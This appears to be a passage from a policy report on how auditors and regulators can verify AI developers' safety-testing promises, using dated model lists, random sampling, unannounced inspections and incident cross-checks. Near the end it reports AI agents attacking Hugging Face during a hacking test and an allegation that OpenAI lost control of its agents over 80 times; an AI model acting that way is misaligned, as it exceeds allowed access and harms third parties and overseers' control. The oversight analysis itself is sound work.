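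A company's position also depends on what the scorer chose to count. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index but satisfied only 53% of the White House indicators. The two scores cover different years and questions, so they don't contradict each other, but neither should be read as a measure of how safe IBM's models are.

Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed companies' behavior, because a company that had always tested its models would earn the same point as one that started testing because of its commitment. To find out, researchers would need records from before the commitments, and the companies hold most of those.

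### One promise in a form that outsiders can check

A company might promise to test every new frontier model for cyber capability before internal use. In a weak report on that promise, the company would state that it has a policy requiring these tests and has trained its staff to follow it. Both statements could be true even if the company had never tested a model.

A strong report would list every model, with the date of its test, the date of its first use, any exception and the person who approved it. An extract from an invented company's list might look like this:

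| Model | Cyber test finished | First internal use | Exception approved by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-17 | 3 March | 10 March | None needed |
| A-18 | 2 April | 28 March | Head of security, 27 March |
| A-19 | No test | 5 May | Nobody |

The company kept its promise for A-17 but not for A-18 or A-19. Somebody at least took responsibility for A-18, and an auditor could ask the head of security why the model couldn't wait five days. A-19 is more worrying because it suggests that staff can start using a model without anyone checking whether it has been tested.

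The promise needs three definitions for the list to be useful. First, "new model" has to include versions that the company has trained further. Otherwise, staff could test one version and use another. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that the model card summary did not mention them. Such changes may well be harmless, but the developer should have to record them.

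The promise needs to define "tested" by naming a test and a minimum effort, since otherwise a five-minute quiz about computer security would count. It also needs to define when "internal use" begins, because nobody can test a model without running it. The institute's survey distinguishes between development access, for the teams building or testing a model, and broad deployment, when many teams can use it for ordinary work. The promise could allow development access before the test has finished, but not broad deployment.

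The definition matters in practice. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished safety-testing its model only after broad internal deployment. That would break a promise to complete outside tests before that deployment, but not necessarily this promise, because OpenAI might have run its own hacking tests earlier. A dated list of tests would show whether it did.

Even perfect compliance with reporting rules would leave some risk, because safety tests can themselves cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, so a developer also needs rules for running such tests safely.

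### How many models an auditor has to check

Suppose a developer used 40 new models in a year and broke its promise for 8 of them. An auditor picks 10 at random and looks up the original records. The chance that all 10 come from the 32 compliant models is:

(32/40) × (31/39) × … × (23/31) = 0.076

The auditor therefore has about a 92% chance of finding at least one broken promise by checking only a quarter of the models. This holds only if the list of 40 is complete.

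If the developer leaves all 8 offending models off the list, the auditor can check every remaining entry and find nothing wrong. If it leaves off 6, only 2 of the 34 models on the list are offending ones, and a sample of 10 has only a 51% chance of including at least one of them. The omissions could be accidental, since a research team might never have told the compliance department about its models.

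To look for missing models, the auditor should start from a record other than the developer's list, such as the computing cluster's logs, the list of models that staff can select, or bills from a cloud provider. The auditor picks 10 models at random from that record and checks whether each is on the developer's list. If the logs show 40 models and the list omits 8 of them, the auditor has a 92% chance of catching at least one omission. A cloud provider's bills are the best starting point because the developer doesn't control them.

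Random sampling often misses rare failures. If only one of the 40 models broke the rule, a sample of 10 would include it 25% of the time, and that model might be the most dangerous. But software can compare the two dates for all 40 models in seconds, so an auditor needs to sample only for slower work, such as checking whether the testers seriously tried to draw out the model's abilities. That sample should always include the most capable models.

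### Writing rules that are harder to satisfy on paper

A reporting rule should require developers to report how often a promise applied and how often they kept it, based on a complete list of cases. Britain's government couldn't say how many companies had ignored the Modern Slavery Act because it had no complete list of the companies the Act covered. The form should have separate answers for "complied", "did not comply", "did not apply" and "don't know", so that a company with nothing to watermark isn't counted as complying and a company that can't trace its minerals has to say so.

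The developer should set its definitions before the reporting period starts, and software should record the dates automatically where possible. A named person should approve each exception. Officials should be more lenient about an exception the developer recorded openly than about one they discover later.

At least one reported figure should also measure the result. A list of completed hacking tests describes only the process, so an official should be able to have someone else repeat a few of them. Regulators value independent pollution measurements for the same reason. Short and Toffel's findings suggest repeating more tests at developers with a poor record.

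### What if developers game the indicators?

The main objection to such detailed rules is that people learn to satisfy the indicator instead of its purpose. Hospitals in England had a target of dealing with nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes patients waiting in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of meeting the target. A developer could similarly run a trivial test an hour before first use, call a new model an update of an old one, or give half the company "development access".

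An indicator can still be useful even if it is gamed. Bevan and Hood also reported that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in mid-2004. Some of that improvement may have been false, but probably not all of it. A vague promise is easier to game than a precise one, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

One remedy is to change what the auditor examines each year, without telling the developer in advance. The auditor might rerun the hacking tests on three models one year and interview the people who approved exceptions the next. To allow comparison between years, a regulator could collect the same few figures every year, such as the number of models that staff used before testing, and vary the rest.

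Unannounced checks leave a developer less time to tidy its records. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group. The study shows that random inspections can change conduct, though it doesn't isolate the effect of surprise.

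People may behave better while an inspector is present, even when the visit is a surprise. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied 1,984 surprise inspections. Among patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that hospitals perform slightly better than usual during inspections. An inspector of AI developers should therefore spend much of the visit on logs from the preceding months, which staff can't improve by being careful that day.

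Regulators can also check reports against incidents, which give them a sample of cases that the developer didn't choose. When an internal model breaks into a system, an official can look it up on the list. If the model is missing, the list is incomplete, and if it is listed with a low hacking score, the test was probably too weak. If OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times, as California alleges, officials have many cases to check. This works only for incidents that somebody notices and reports, so an official should be wary of a developer with a flawless list and no reported incidents.
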